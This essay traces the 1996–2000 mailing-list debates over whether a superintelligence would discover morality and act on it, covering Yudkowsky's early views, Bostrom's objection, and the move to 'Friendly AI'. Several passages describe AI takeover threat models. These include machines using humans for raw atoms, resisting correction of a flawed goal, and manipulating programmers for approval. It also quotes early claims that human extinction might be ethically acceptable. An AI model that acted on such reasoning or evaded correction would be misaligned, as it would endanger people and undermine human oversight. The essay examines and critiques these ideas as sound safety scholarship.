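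Yudkowsky also argued that people could not count on buying the sunlight. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade saves the stronger country one hour of work in 26 and the weaker one five in 50. He accepted the theorem but pointed out that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. After the car arrived, horses went to glue factories because their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay. To outbid a superintelligence for sunlight, humanity would have to produce more with it than the superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standard of value.

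This is his 1999 objection with figures added, and it defeats the argument from trade alone. It is less effective against the argument from law. Although Arnault won't give a stranger $77, the police are one reason he doesn't take that amount from strangers. The comparison assumes the sunlight already belongs to the superintelligence. If people on Earth held an enforceable title to it, the superintelligence would have to make them an offer, which they could decline.

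Yudkowsky's other example is more relevant to whether anyone would enforce such a title. Europeans who reached the Americas did not always find peaceful trade with the inhabitants more profitable than taking their land. The settlers continued to enforce deeds and contracts among themselves, through their own courts, while they took the inhabitants' land.

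## 1996–1998: The argument that a superintelligence would discover morality and obey it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 17 in late 1996, believed that a mind far smarter than ours would work out what was right and then do it. He therefore saw no need for restraints, whereas Hanson hoped that trade and law would restrain machines that had no affection for people. Yudkowsky defended his argument on the Extropians list and kept revising it until about 2000, when he concluded that a machine's goals would come from its design.

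### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the web essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November. He said it would show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans were, and why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. In the essay, he also instructed readers to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and called this the "Interim Meaning of Life". It was interim because he didn't know the real meaning of life. He expected a superintelligence to find it, so people could work on building one and leave the question to it.

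The essay's original wording is hard to recover. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than a revision from 2000. Yudkowsky's messages to the list are therefore better evidence of what he thought in 1996. In one, he quoted the essay's definition of smartness in terms of what a mind finds obvious and what it can comprehend or invent. He then described a "Perceptual Transcend", a jump after which everything a mind could once only invent becomes obvious to it. He thought a mind one such jump beyond us could take in all of human knowledge as we take in a picture. He admitted he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds.

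Readers objected to the instruction almost at once. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded a message from Tim Freeman, who disagreed that the goal should be to reach the Singularity as soon as possible. Anders Sandberg worried that the Singularity was the kind of idea that leads to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky replied that it freed people to concentrate on near-term work. Then a professor who liked "Staring" said he might as well retire, and Yudkowsky (1997) conceded Sandberg's point in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*.

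### From a tissue to the meaning of life

Damien Sullivan, who wrote from Caltech under the name Twirlip of Greymist, asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. As far as he was concerned, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. On 3 December Yudkowsky answered with an account of how minds handle goals.

Suppose a woman crosses the room to get a tissue. She wants the tissue to blow her nose, and she wants to blow her nose to stop an itch. Each goal gets its value from the next one, and by keeping track of this she can save herself effort, since she needn't cross the room if there is a tissue within reach. The series stops at the itch, which evolution made unpleasant. Yudkowsky thought that most human goals end this way, either in something evolution installed or in something we learned as children and haven't questioned yet. He continued roughly as follows:

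1. A goal needs a justification, and the goals that evolution installed have none.
2. A mind that questions all its goals will therefore form the idea of a goal that justifies itself and needs no other goal behind it. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life.
3. Such a goal depends on nothing else, so it does not depend on the observer and holds for every mind.
4. A superintelligence, or Power, will question all its goals automatically. If it hasn't yet found the Meaning, it will adopt the interim goal of looking for it.
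5. As long as the Meaning, or the search for it, can override the goals that were there at the start, the Power will be ethical.

A mind can form the idea of something that doesn't exist, as mathematicians do when they use the idea of a largest prime number to prove that there isn't one. Yudkowsky compared his self-justifying goal to the First Cause, which explains why anything exists and has no cause itself, but this comparison helps only people who already believe in a First Cause. Sullivan replied that he expected no answer to either question, and wrote that the universe exists and life "lives and breeds".

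Another correspondent told Yudkowsky that the term "self-justifying" was empty, because justification is a relation between two different things, and if anything could justify itself then everything could. Yudkowsky pointed out that some sentences refer to themselves and most do not, which is a good answer to the second objection. But self-referring sentences are easy to write ("This sentence has five words"), while his only example of a self-justifying thing was the reason why anything exists at all, which nobody has identified.

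A goal that rests on no further goal also need not be the same for everyone. The evolved goals in his own account rest on no further goal, and they differ between species. He would say that those goals lack a justification, while the Meaning has one that any mind could follow. He needed to establish that claim, but he did not say what the justification was.

The tissue example also shows why a mind might never question its final goals. The woman benefits from asking whether she needs to cross the room because the answer may help her stop the itch sooner. Asking whether she should stop the itch at all would not help her stop it. Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to question one's goals is an advantage, but an advantage is always for some purpose. A machine whose only goal was making steel would have good reason to question its plans, but no obvious reason to ask whether steel was worth making.

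Yudkowsky acknowledged that his conclusion depended on whether the Meaning could override built-in goals. He therefore advised programmers not to "screw around with Laws of Robotics", because a built-in law might stop the machine from doing what it had found to be right. This advice makes sense if the moral-insight argument is sound, but otherwise following it would remove the only protection people would have had.

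Yudkowsky finished by telling Sullivan that the Powers "won't knock us off". This conclusion also assumes that human lives have objective meaning. He believed they did, partly on faith and partly for reasons he hadn't published. If they had none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't care if superintelligences ground people up for "spare atoms". Sullivan replied, "I care." He also asked how Yudkowsky could know that a Power that found the Meaning would be ethical when he didn't know what the Meaning was. We can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing her moves because we know she is trying to win, but Yudkowsky could not say what a Power would be trying to do.

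### The Prime Directive

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had turned these ideas into a design. He announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", a half-finished document of about 210 kilobytes, in *SITE* (Yudkowsky 1998). It described a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve its own code until it became superintelligent. The document's Prime Directive was that programmers must never let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the AI, and its table of contents listed "No Asimov Laws".

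The Australian novelist Damien Broderick thought this showed "a touching faith in human powers of understanding and consistency". He asked how a limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that by this reasoning people might as well put in every coercion they wanted, and that doing so would be suicidal. But Broderick's doubt was a reason for caution about any set of goals, including an empty one.

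Mike Lorrey came closest to Yudkowsky's conclusion. He proposed telling the AI to choose whatever best served its own long-term rational self-interest. Lorrey expected it to work out moral behaviour without hardwired rules, because the choices that benefited it most would also harm others least. Yudkowsky called the proposal "exactly wrong". He argued that if the AI could not arrive at self-interest by pure logic, then self-interest was a coercion like any other. Later that day he told Lorrey that programmers weren't supposed to tell the AI anything. Yudkowsky was right that Lorrey had built in a goal. Like the argument from trade, Lorrey's rule would protect only those who could pay or retaliate.

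A member named Rob Harris suggested that an AI would do nothing spontaneously if nobody programmed it to want anything. Yudkowsky agreed enthusiastically and blamed the usual story of robot rebellion on writers who imagined AIs as repressed humans. But such an AI wouldn't search for the meaning of life either, which his own design was supposed to do. In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Nick Bostrom he had a formal result showing that any goal system using a certain kind of probabilistic logic would generate its own goals, whatever goals it started with. His demonstration began with a blank slate and a pair of opposites, P and not-P.

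In a message the following month, Yudkowsky explained more clearly how a blank slate could prefer either of them. By then he had separated the design from objective morality. The AI would assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", and he thought this was enough to let it choose. But a machine that looks for the most correct option and then takes it already has the goal of doing whatever is most correct, and its programmers would have had to give it that goal.

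In a companion essay, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, argued that arbitrary goals would in any case not survive self-improvement. Whenever an AI redesigns itself, it may drop a goal. If the goal rests on a truth, the AI can work it out again, as a mathematician can prove a forgotten theorem again. Nothing would restore an arbitrary goal, such as the enjoyment of chocolate. If an AI had a 1% chance of losing its taste for chocolate at each redesign, the chance that this taste would survive 500 redesigns is

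0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Yudkowsky thought it 85% likely that beyond some level of intelligence the logical goals were certain to win. This argument is more persuasive than anything in the 1996 message, because it doesn't require a sudden conversion and lets small losses add up. But an AI that wants chocolate has a reason to make sure that its next version will want it too, since otherwise the next version won't try to get any. A careful AI might reduce the risk of losing the goal at each redesign to far less than 1%. And the AI can work out a lost goal again only if there are truths about what a mind should want. Yudkowsky simply asserted this when he wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth".

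He was no longer confident that the truth would favour humans. He admitted that he had predicted ethical Powers without any idea of what "ethical" meant. He now thought humanity's prospects depended only on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force.

| If superintelligences | then humans |
|---|---|
| need atoms and do not value humans | die |
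| need atoms and value humans | become superintelligent or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
| value humans and upgrade them by force | become superintelligent |
| value humans and do not force them | live in a simulated world until they grow up |
| neither need atoms nor value humans | probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are left alone |

Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said that the arguments changed every month. His separate list of sixteen ways humans and superintelligences might coexist ended with the possibility that superintelligences would keep goals that humans had programmed into them. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned everyone not to try it. Two years later he accepted that programmers could give an AI default goals in case life turned out to have no meaning.

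Yudkowsky's tone in public was exalted. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, his family and the human race, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". Moravec had consoled himself in much the same way. Yudkowsky added that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes were anywhere from 0% to 90%.

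### A bet on meaning

A calculation explains how he could be so indifferent to the odds. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it from memory. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and let Δ be how much better it is, if life does have meaning, to build a superintelligence than not to build one. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and the choice makes no difference. The expected advantage of building is then

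p × Δ + (1 − p) × 0.

With p = 0.01 and Δ = 100, this comes to 1. With p = 0.0001, it comes to 0.01, still positive. So even someone nearly certain that life is meaningless should build the machine, because only the case in which life has meaning affects the choice.

The arithmetic is correct, but everything depends on Δ being positive. If building a superintelligence would be a terrible mistake, Δ might be −100 and the same calculation would tell people not to build it. Suppose that life has meaning and that building the machine turns out well with probability r. A good result gains 100, and a bad one loses 1,000 because nobody can recover from extinction. Then

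Δ = 100 × r − 1,000 × (1 − r),

which is positive only if r is above about 91%. People who feared superintelligence were disputing r, and the calculation gives no information about it.

As Yudkowsky remembered it, his answer was that anyone who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was claiming either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, in which case no one could object to building the machine. He left out the possibility that the superintelligence would do something wrong, which he could ignore only because he already assumed that a superintelligence does whatever is right. He had wanted an inescapable argument to replace his intuitive one, but the new argument still depended on it.

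The term for a meaningless life causes trouble too. Sullivan had said that he cared whether people lived, with or without an objective meaning. Suppose his concern gives building the machine a cost of 2 in that case, on the same scale. The expected advantage becomes

0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.98,

and he should not build it. The young Yudkowsky would have replied that such concern has no real value if life is meaningless, so it can't share a scale with things that do. But a mother who becomes convinced that the universe has no purpose doesn't become indifferent to whether her children live. She still has something to lose, and the calculation ignores it.

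### Yudkowsky on his younger self

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky blamed his mistake partly on treating utility as a substance that outcomes contain. He had taken "life is meaningless" to mean that no outcome contained any utility. But a decision depends on whether one outcome is better than another. If every outcome contained 100 units, the choice would also make no difference, so a world in which everything was equally meaningful would drop out of the calculation just as a meaningless one would.

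He also said he had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out. He never noticed he was assuming that whatever would compel an arbitrary mind is the same as what humans mean by "right". The two could easily differ. If some argument compelled every possible mind to count grains of sand, counting sand would still not be what people mean by acting rightly.

Philosophers since Hume have objected that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone. Yudkowsky recalled answering that similar reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing seems to come from another real thing. He therefore grouped morality with existence and conscious experience as three problems that were too hard for humans and probably linked. The feeling of pleasure was his best candidate for something good in itself. He suspected that explaining it would take new physics and that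 only a superintelligence could do so. By 2008 he thought he had been making plans around gaps in his own understanding.

In a companion piece, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he traced the belief to his upbringing. His parents had played down intelligence and praised experience, especially when he questioned their religion, and he concluded that people who belittled intelligence didn't understand it. When somebody told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being good, he took this as another example of belittling it. He thought that he had used his intelligence to build his own moral code, and that one couldn't explain the prisoner's dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee example shows that moral reasoning takes some intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough, because a swindler can use an understanding of the prisoner's dilemma to cheat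 people more effectively.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections a decade later, while arguing against his earlier views. He warned that memory is fallible and said that rereading his old writings would be too painful. The surviving texts support his account on several points. In 1996 he compared the meaning of life to a First Cause, and in 1998 he wrote that the case in which life is meaningless "cancels out" and named pleasure as the most likely objective good.

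### Plato, Kant and the machine

The moral-insight argument is much older than the Extropians list, and some versions are better than Yudkowsky's. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that people do wrong only through ignorance, because nobody who knows what is best willingly does something else. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, and that a perfectly rational being would follow it without needing a command.

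A defender of the argument could argue that people have discovered some moral truths partly by reasoning, as when arguments helped to turn many of them against slavery, sometimes against their own interests. On this view, someone who recognises a decisive reason to do something and doesn't do it is irrational, much like someone who accepts the premises of a proof and rejects its conclusion. A superintelligence would recognise more of these reasons than we do and would be irrational less often, so it would behave better than we do. Programmers who fixed its goals in advance might only lock in the prejudices of their own time.

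This version does not depend on a self-justifying goal or on a bet, and many philosophers accept some part of it. How well humans would do still depends on which moral theory is true. A theory that counts only total happiness might justify destroying them, whereas Kant's forbids treating people merely as means and would rule out using them as raw material. The history of slavery is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the people persuaded by arguments against it could already feel sympathy. The arguments gave them reasons to extend that sympathy to people they had ignored. A machine might follow every step of such an argument and feel nothing for the slaves. It is much less clear whether the machine would then be making a mistake in reasoning, and Bostrom soon pressed Yudkowsky on that point.

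## 1998–1999: The objection that knowing what is right need not move a machine to do it

In December 1998 Nick Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, joined an argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Hughes on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky had written that he wanted to do the right thing, that it took intelligence to find out what that was, and that he therefore had to create a higher intelligence "to accept orders from". His allegiance was to the Singularity first and to humanity second. Hughes (1998) answered that his own allegiance was to himself first, then to the people he cared about, and that he would give up logic if it stood in the way of his survival.

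Yudkowsky (1998) called the wish to survive "genetic puppet strings". He thought goals corresponded to something real, much as the things people see usually correspond to physical objects, so choosing a wrong goal was like hallucinating. Hughes (1998) pointed out that Yudkowsky's logic came from an evolved brain too. That is true, but arithmetic also comes from evolved brains and is no less reliable for it. Hughes also remarked that a faster and more complex mind would not necessarily be wiser, and Bostrom soon developed a similar doubt into an argument.

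### What people already know

Yudkowsky's case for hurrying began from the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Bostrom denied this on 4 December, saying that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people know even a few such truths, he argued, one of them might be that those now alive should have a chance to survive the Singularity. He felt "pretty sure" that if waiting a year would greatly improve everyone's chances, it would be right to wait.

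Yudkowsky said only that there was at least a 90% probability that such torture was not right, though he would "cheerfully shoot" the torturer. He argued that if saving the people now alive was objectively right, the superintelligences would see this and save them, and that otherwise they would have no reason to. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if morality did not bind the superintelligences, but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

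Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was certain that an objective morality existed. When Hal Finney asked how anyone could single out one moral system from the infinitely many possible ways of ranking actions, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know whether there was an objective morality and could only hope so. Bostrom (1998) told another member that if there were any objective truths in ethics, the wrongness of torture for fun was one of them, but he did not claim that there were any. His main objection to Yudkowsky does not depend on whether such truths exist.

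### Recognising and being moved

Bostrom made that objection in his next message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted at length before attacking it. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," Bostrom wrote. He noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he didn't see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise good and bad, but whether it would act accordingly was "a different question". That depended on how much weight it gave to morality in its plans. He therefore proposed building strong moral drives into superintelligences and linking those drives to a moral system that highly valued human survival.

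A poacher may know the game laws better than most honest people, because he needs to know what could get him arrested. Similarly, a machine that deals with people will find it useful to know what they consider right, whatever it wants from them. An intelligent machine therefore tends to learn this under almost any goal, but its intelligence doesn't make it want to act on what it learns.

In moral philosophy, externalism is the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved at all to do it. Internalists deny this. Yudkowsky called his own philosophy "Externalism" because it placed morality outside the mind, but his confidence in superintelligences was internalist in the philosophers' sense. In an exchange with Caplan (2016), he included "moral internalism is false" in his summary of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence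 could be combined with nearly any final goal.

An internalist could say that the poacher only predicts other people's moral judgements and makes none himself. That may be true, but a superintelligence might also predict every human moral judgement and make none of its own, and then internalism would not help us predict what it will do. And if a mind is only weakly motivated to do what is right, other motives may outweigh that one.

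Bostrom's examples of wicked humans are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of these people had false moral beliefs and all of them had evolved appetites that a machine need not share. But Yudkowsky still needed a reason to expect good behaviour, since he was the one predicting it. Fabulich (1998) had asked him for one on 4 December. Yudkowsky had written that people who choose a new system of values do so by the standards of their current one, and that he wanted to jump out of the system and choose "the real answer". Fabulich wrote that "just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent", and asked why a superintelligence would be able to jump out of the system if people could not.

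### Defining "human"

Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer", but he argued mainly that carrying it out would be dangerous. The programmers might choose the wrong values, or two of the values might conflict and the machine "might try to remove the source of the conflict". He then asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, a machine that valued human survival might keep people alive for "googolplexes of years", forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming long after their minds had gone. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a quick death. The harm in this story comes from the machine doing what its programmers asked, not from wickedness or stupidity.

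He thought any choice of values would have the same problem. As the machine developed, errors in the original formulation would either cancel out, in which case it would make the correct moral choices anyway, or build up, with unpredictable results. He therefore thought programmers should make the AI look for correct answers, "not a particular set of answers".

Yudkowsky gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of leading to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. But people would be enhancing their own intelligence too, so somebody would have to forbid this or impose the same constraints on them. For lasting constraints on humans he took off another factor of 100:

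0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the alternative really is extermination, even a 1% chance of paradise is worth taking unless failure is worse than death. Let P be how much better paradise is than extinction, and H how much worse Yudkowsky's hell is. If every failure leads to hell, the constraints are worth trying only if

0.01 × P > 0.99 × H,

so paradise has to be more than 99 times as good as hell is bad. At odds of 1 in 10,000 it has to be 9,999 times as good. But many failures would presumably just kill everyone, which is no worse than the alternative. If only one failure in a thousand leads to hell, then at the 1% odds paradise needs to be only about a tenth as good as hell is bad. Yudkowsky did not estimate how common such failures would be, and he didn't explain where the 1% came from.

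Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that the machine's intelligence would help, since a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and how they intended them to apply in particular cases. The programmers would have to define a moral system that valued human survival and people's gradual growth into posthumans, and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if they got it wrong. Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked," but he thought the risk of Yudkowsky's hell was slim. He suggested reducing it further with a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision.

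This is a good answer to the example, because a machine that understood what its makers meant, and wanted to do it, would not keep them screaming. But the programmers would have to install that desire while the machine was still too simple to understand what they meant. They might easily install a slightly different one, such as a desire for their approval, which a superintelligence could satisfy by manipulating them. The democratic clause also has to specify who may vote. If an uploaded person makes a million copies of herself, deciding whether she has a million votes again requires a definition of a human.

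Yudkowsky's alternative was no safer, since somebody would have to program the search for correct answers and the wish to act on them, and errors in that programming could build up too. He also said very little about motivation. He replied "I hope not" when Bostrom warned that superintelligences built in the wrong way might not be moral.

Bostrom therefore had the stronger argument about whether knowing what is right motivates a machine to do it. Yudkowsky saw more clearly how hard it would be to write human values down safely, whereas Bostrom told him he could probably think of some good safety measures "if you put your mind to it". They could both be right, in which case a superintelligence would not be good by default and would be very hard to make good.

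### "An implementation issue"

Bostrom wanted to select a superintelligence's values so that it would have no wish to hurt anyone. He compared this to a society that needs no police because nobody wants to commit crimes. Billy Brown, a list member, told him to "trust the programmers on programming questions" (Brown 1998). Brown argued that nobody knew how to build a superhuman AI, that people could only make something that might evolve into one, and that the constraints they put on it could not work in a system that changed so much.

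In February 1999 Bostrom answered that a superintelligence could be free to change its fundamental values and still not want to. He proposed respect for human rights as one of these values, and a machine that held it would have a reason to keep it. But that reason protects the value only once the machine can foresee what a change would do, and the machine might lose the value before then. For machines without that foresight, Bostrom suggested cruder safeguards, such as giving household robots instincts that made them unable to harm people.

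Brown also objected that programming a moral code into a sentient being was mind control. Bostrom replied that responsible parents impart values to their children all the time. When Brown asked how anyone could ensure that an AI obeyed its moral directives, Bostrom was pleased that they had "narrowed it down to an implementation issue". He suggested giving a superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its human creators had intended. Brown replied that he had meant machines of human or moderately superhuman intelligence, and that a set of moral principles doesn't determine what such a machine will decide to do. Most of Yudkowsky's objections to Bostrom in December were also about implementation. Bostrom had hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on controlling superintelligence. He later discussed the goals of such machines in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial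 Intelligence* (2003).

### Whether extermination could be right

Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans "whether it's moral or not". Yudkowsky thought this would be as immoral as torturing little children to death, and more certainly immoral. On 4 December Yudkowsky had told Hughes he was willing to accept that exterminating humanity "may be the ethically correct thing to do". He would leave the decision to a superintelligence rather than act on it himself, and would not change his mind even if he knew the result would be death. He compared the case to the Cro-Magnons exterminating the Neanderthals, and said he couldn't decide whether he would have prevented it.

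Hughes had argued that he was more certain of his own awareness than of any reasoning about the Singularity. Yudkowsky correctly replied that being sure something exists doesn't make it good. He thought that, if life has meaning, the Singularity was 98% likely to be good and human awareness only 40% likely. Hughes responded by asking whether Yudkowsky would choose to join the Borg if they arrived that day. The Borg are *Star Trek* villains who absorb other species in pursuit of perfection. Their technology is far ahead of ours, but few viewers conclude that their ethics are too. Anyone who trusts a superintelligence because it is more advanced has to explain why they wouldn't trust the Borg for the same reason.

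A member who posted as Zenarchy expected a superintelligence to let people practise whatever morality they liked at home. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the Singularity was "not some magic box that contains everything you want". He recalled once predicting titanic powers with no reason to avoid flattening anything in their way, and predicting that people would approve if they were intelligent enough. No human objection could count against the second prediction, because anyone who objected could be dismissed as not yet intelligent enough.

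Bostrom thought people should protect themselves even if it was slightly immoral, simply because they wanted to survive. Yudkowsky was asking them to "engineer our own martyrdom". He also recommended human survival as a kind of moral insurance. The universe has room for a few humans who refuse to upload, so keeping them would cost little, whereas letting a selfish superintelligence destroy them might turn out to be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. On Yudkowsky's own figure of 40%, keeping humans is the better bet if

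0.4 × L > 0.6 × c,

where L is the loss if humans die and their lives were valuable, and c is the cost of keeping them if their lives were not. L has to be only one and a half times c. This makes the insurance look very cheap, provided that programmers can arrange it without the kind of error that leaves people screaming for ever.

### A coin toss, and soon

By March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of "making it". He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to become superintelligent, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Den Otter, a list member who trusted nobody, concluded that he should move to Mars and delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself, because any other Power would have him at its mercy. He added that objective morality could "go and kiss my ass" if it required him to die.

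Yudkowsky replied that if Powers made from AIs were hostile, Powers made from humans almost certainly would be too, so only the first human to become one would survive. He put den Otter's chance of being that person at one in a hundred at most, and expected AI to be possible much sooner than uploading. Den Otter would therefore do better to help create an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

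Later that day Yudkowsky called the Powers' treatment of humanity a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He still thought this gave humans about ten times as good a chance as all the other happy outcomes combined. The estimate was consistent with the 98% he had given in December, because he thought the Singularity could be good and still kill everyone.

These odds are a good argument against den Otter's plan, but Bostrom's was to build the superintelligence with good values, taking longer over it if necessary. Yudkowsky's figures suggest that a delay would not need to achieve much. Suppose the 30% was the chance that humanity would reach 2020 without destroying itself, and that the danger was the same in each of the 21 years. The chance of getting through any one year is then

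0.3^(1/21) ≈ 94.4%.

An extra year of waiting would be worth the risk if the work done in it raised the odds of good treatment from 50% to more than

50% / 0.944 ≈ 53%.

Yudkowsky had told Bostrom that delay always made matters worse, though how much worse depended on circumstances. He argued that as nanotechnology improved, a single person would be able to destroy the world, and any group big enough to control the technology would include somebody who cheated. This may show that delay is dangerous, but not that the danger outweighs everything people could do with the time. He also expected the danger much too soon, since nobody fought a war with nanotechnology before 2015.

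Lyle Burkhead, who ran a sceptical website, told the participants that they were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. He wanted people to check their ideas against the world, a practice he called "calibration". Yudkowsky answered that no "mysterious protective field" would save humanity from its own mistakes, and that if a 1% chance of destruction was possible, so was a 70% or 95% chance. Yudkowsky was right that a high figure isn't absurd, but this is no reason to believe 70% rather than 1%.

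Brown also wanted speed, but for a more optimistic reason. He expected people to survive either way and hoped to reach practical immortality before more of them died. He thought a Power that arose quickly would soon move on to more exotic technology and would not care about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom replied that if the Power was even slightly better off with those atoms, everyone could be dead, unless people had made sure it was ethical.

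### Lee Daniel Crocker declines

When Mike Lorrey asked whom people would trust to become the first Power, Yudkowsky said he would trust no mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust the AI he was designing more than himself. If a huge organisation uploaded a person, he thought it would probably choose somebody altruistic like Lee Daniel Crocker, another member of the list.

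In a message that Lorrey quoted, Crocker wrote, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them." He said he tolerated people with other goals partly because nobody could yet prove which norms were right, and having such people around kept him honest. He was an altruist because he needed other people's cooperation to get what he wanted, and if that changed, his attitude probably would too. He also considered what he would do if he became superintelligent and worked out that some people's atoms could serve a better purpose, and wrote that he was "more committed to rationality than to humanity". Den Otter agreed that even the most benevolent person could turn into a genocidal Power.

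Yudkowsky was not worried about Crocker, because he thought neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have reached the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". This assumes what Bostrom and Fabulich had questioned. In the same message, though, Yudkowsky allowed that even advanced Powers might be "sensitive to the initial conditions", in which case what their makers put into them would matter enormously.

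Lorrey suggested testing candidates for integrity and imposing hard-wired limits like Asimov's laws until there were perhaps 10,000 uploads to restrain one another. Yudkowsky doubted that integrity would guide a Power, because humans had evolved it as fallible creatures who could hurt one another. He had a firm rule against using humanity for spare atoms, and he planned to give his AI similar precautions. One was that a human should review any change to its goals, since "a small error can amplify itself because you won't want to change it back". But he expected such rules to disappear in a superintelligence, which would no longer be fallible enough to need them.

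His remark about small errors is hard to reconcile with this. If a machine with a slightly wrong goal does not want to correct it, it still will not want to when it is more intelligent. The precautions would then lapse just as the machine became too powerful for anyone else to correct.

By November 1999 Yudkowsky was worried about this himself. He still thought his moral logic was sound for a human, but an AI would need a particular low-level version of it, "and that may not be good". He thought the AI might lack the common sense to avoid doing something dumb to the entire universe. But he was in no less of a hurry. In January 2000 he replied "That's good enough for me!" to den Otter, who had written that without hard data people had to assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction.

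## 2000–2003: The new view that a machine's goals come from its design

By September 2000 Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians list that an AI would be friendly to humans only if its programmers made it so. He was now a research fellow at the new non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an encyclopedia-style entry posted on a blog, gives the Institute's main goal as working out a theory of "Friendly AI" and then writing the software. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to act in ways that benefit humans. The Institute expected the outcome of the Singularity to depend heavily on how people built the first smarter-than-human AI.

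### "Because the programming team put it there"

On 5 September a list member called Zero Powers asked, "Why would AI want to be friendly?" His question came out of a thread congratulating "Eli" and "Brian", presumably on the new Institute. Zero Powers thought that in the machine's place he would resent spending his time on the "puny, little problems" of lesser minds when he could be out exploring. Yudkowsky replied that a human would feel this way because resentment had helped our ancestors catch cheats and avoid exploitation, but a machine has no such ancestors. He added that if all supergoals were arbitrary, which seemed to be "the default scenario", a superintelligence should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

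A supergoal is something a system wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only as a means to a supergoal. Yudkowsky complained that nobody else in the thread was distinguishing the two. Jason Joel Thompson, for example, had suggested that a superior intelligence would detect and get around whatever limited it. Yudkowsky replied that past a certain level of intelligence, people can tell a machine what to achieve but not how to achieve it. An AI whose supergoal was to cure malaria would get around a slow computer or a badly run laboratory, because these delay the cure. It would have no reason to get around the supergoal itself, which doesn't delay the cure. Thompson's principle therefore implies that a smarter machine will pursue its supergoal more effectively, whatever the supergoal is.

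Another member, Jon Reeves, asked why an AI would want to be unfriendly. Exterminating several billion people would take a lot of time and energy, he argued, and most thinking beings value diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would have no motive for hostility, but said the danger was that it would not distinguish humans from other matter and would use them for spare parts. He asked Reeves how a love of diversity would get into an arbitrary piece of source code. For friendliness, he had a simple answer: "Because the programming team put it there." Reeves was right that killing people takes time and energy, but a machine that was already taking the planet apart for some other purpose would need very little more of either.

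Mike Lorrey thought that a superintelligence made by humans would be a product of millions of years of evolution. He expected it to learn how markets work and to help people in return for processing power and more autonomy. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had shaped the machine's makers, and that nobody could assume the machine would behave like them. Lorrey also had to explain why it would want autonomy. He did better when he predicted that programmers would copy a good deal from the human mind, since it was the one example known to work. Yudkowsky said he did this himself, though not blindly. An AI built on a close copy of the brain might well resent taking orders, but that would result from its design, so Lorrey's prediction is compatible with Yudkowsky's principle.

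### Would a smart machine outgrow its goals?

Zero Powers expected that an AI more intelligent than people would begin to ask who it was and whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders. He wondered if it would read Ayn Rand. A member who posted as xgl replied that self-interest is an evolved adaptation, and doubted that a superintelligence would have any special attachment to itself. Zero Powers then wrote that there might be no morality that suits every being, but there is one that works best for each, and an AI would look for the one that suited "the kind of being I am". He very much doubted that it would find obedience to humans best.

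But "best" requires a standard. If a machine wants to help people and asks what it would be best to do, it will conclude that it should help them. It will conclude otherwise only if it already wants something else, and Zero Powers didn't say where this other desire would come from.

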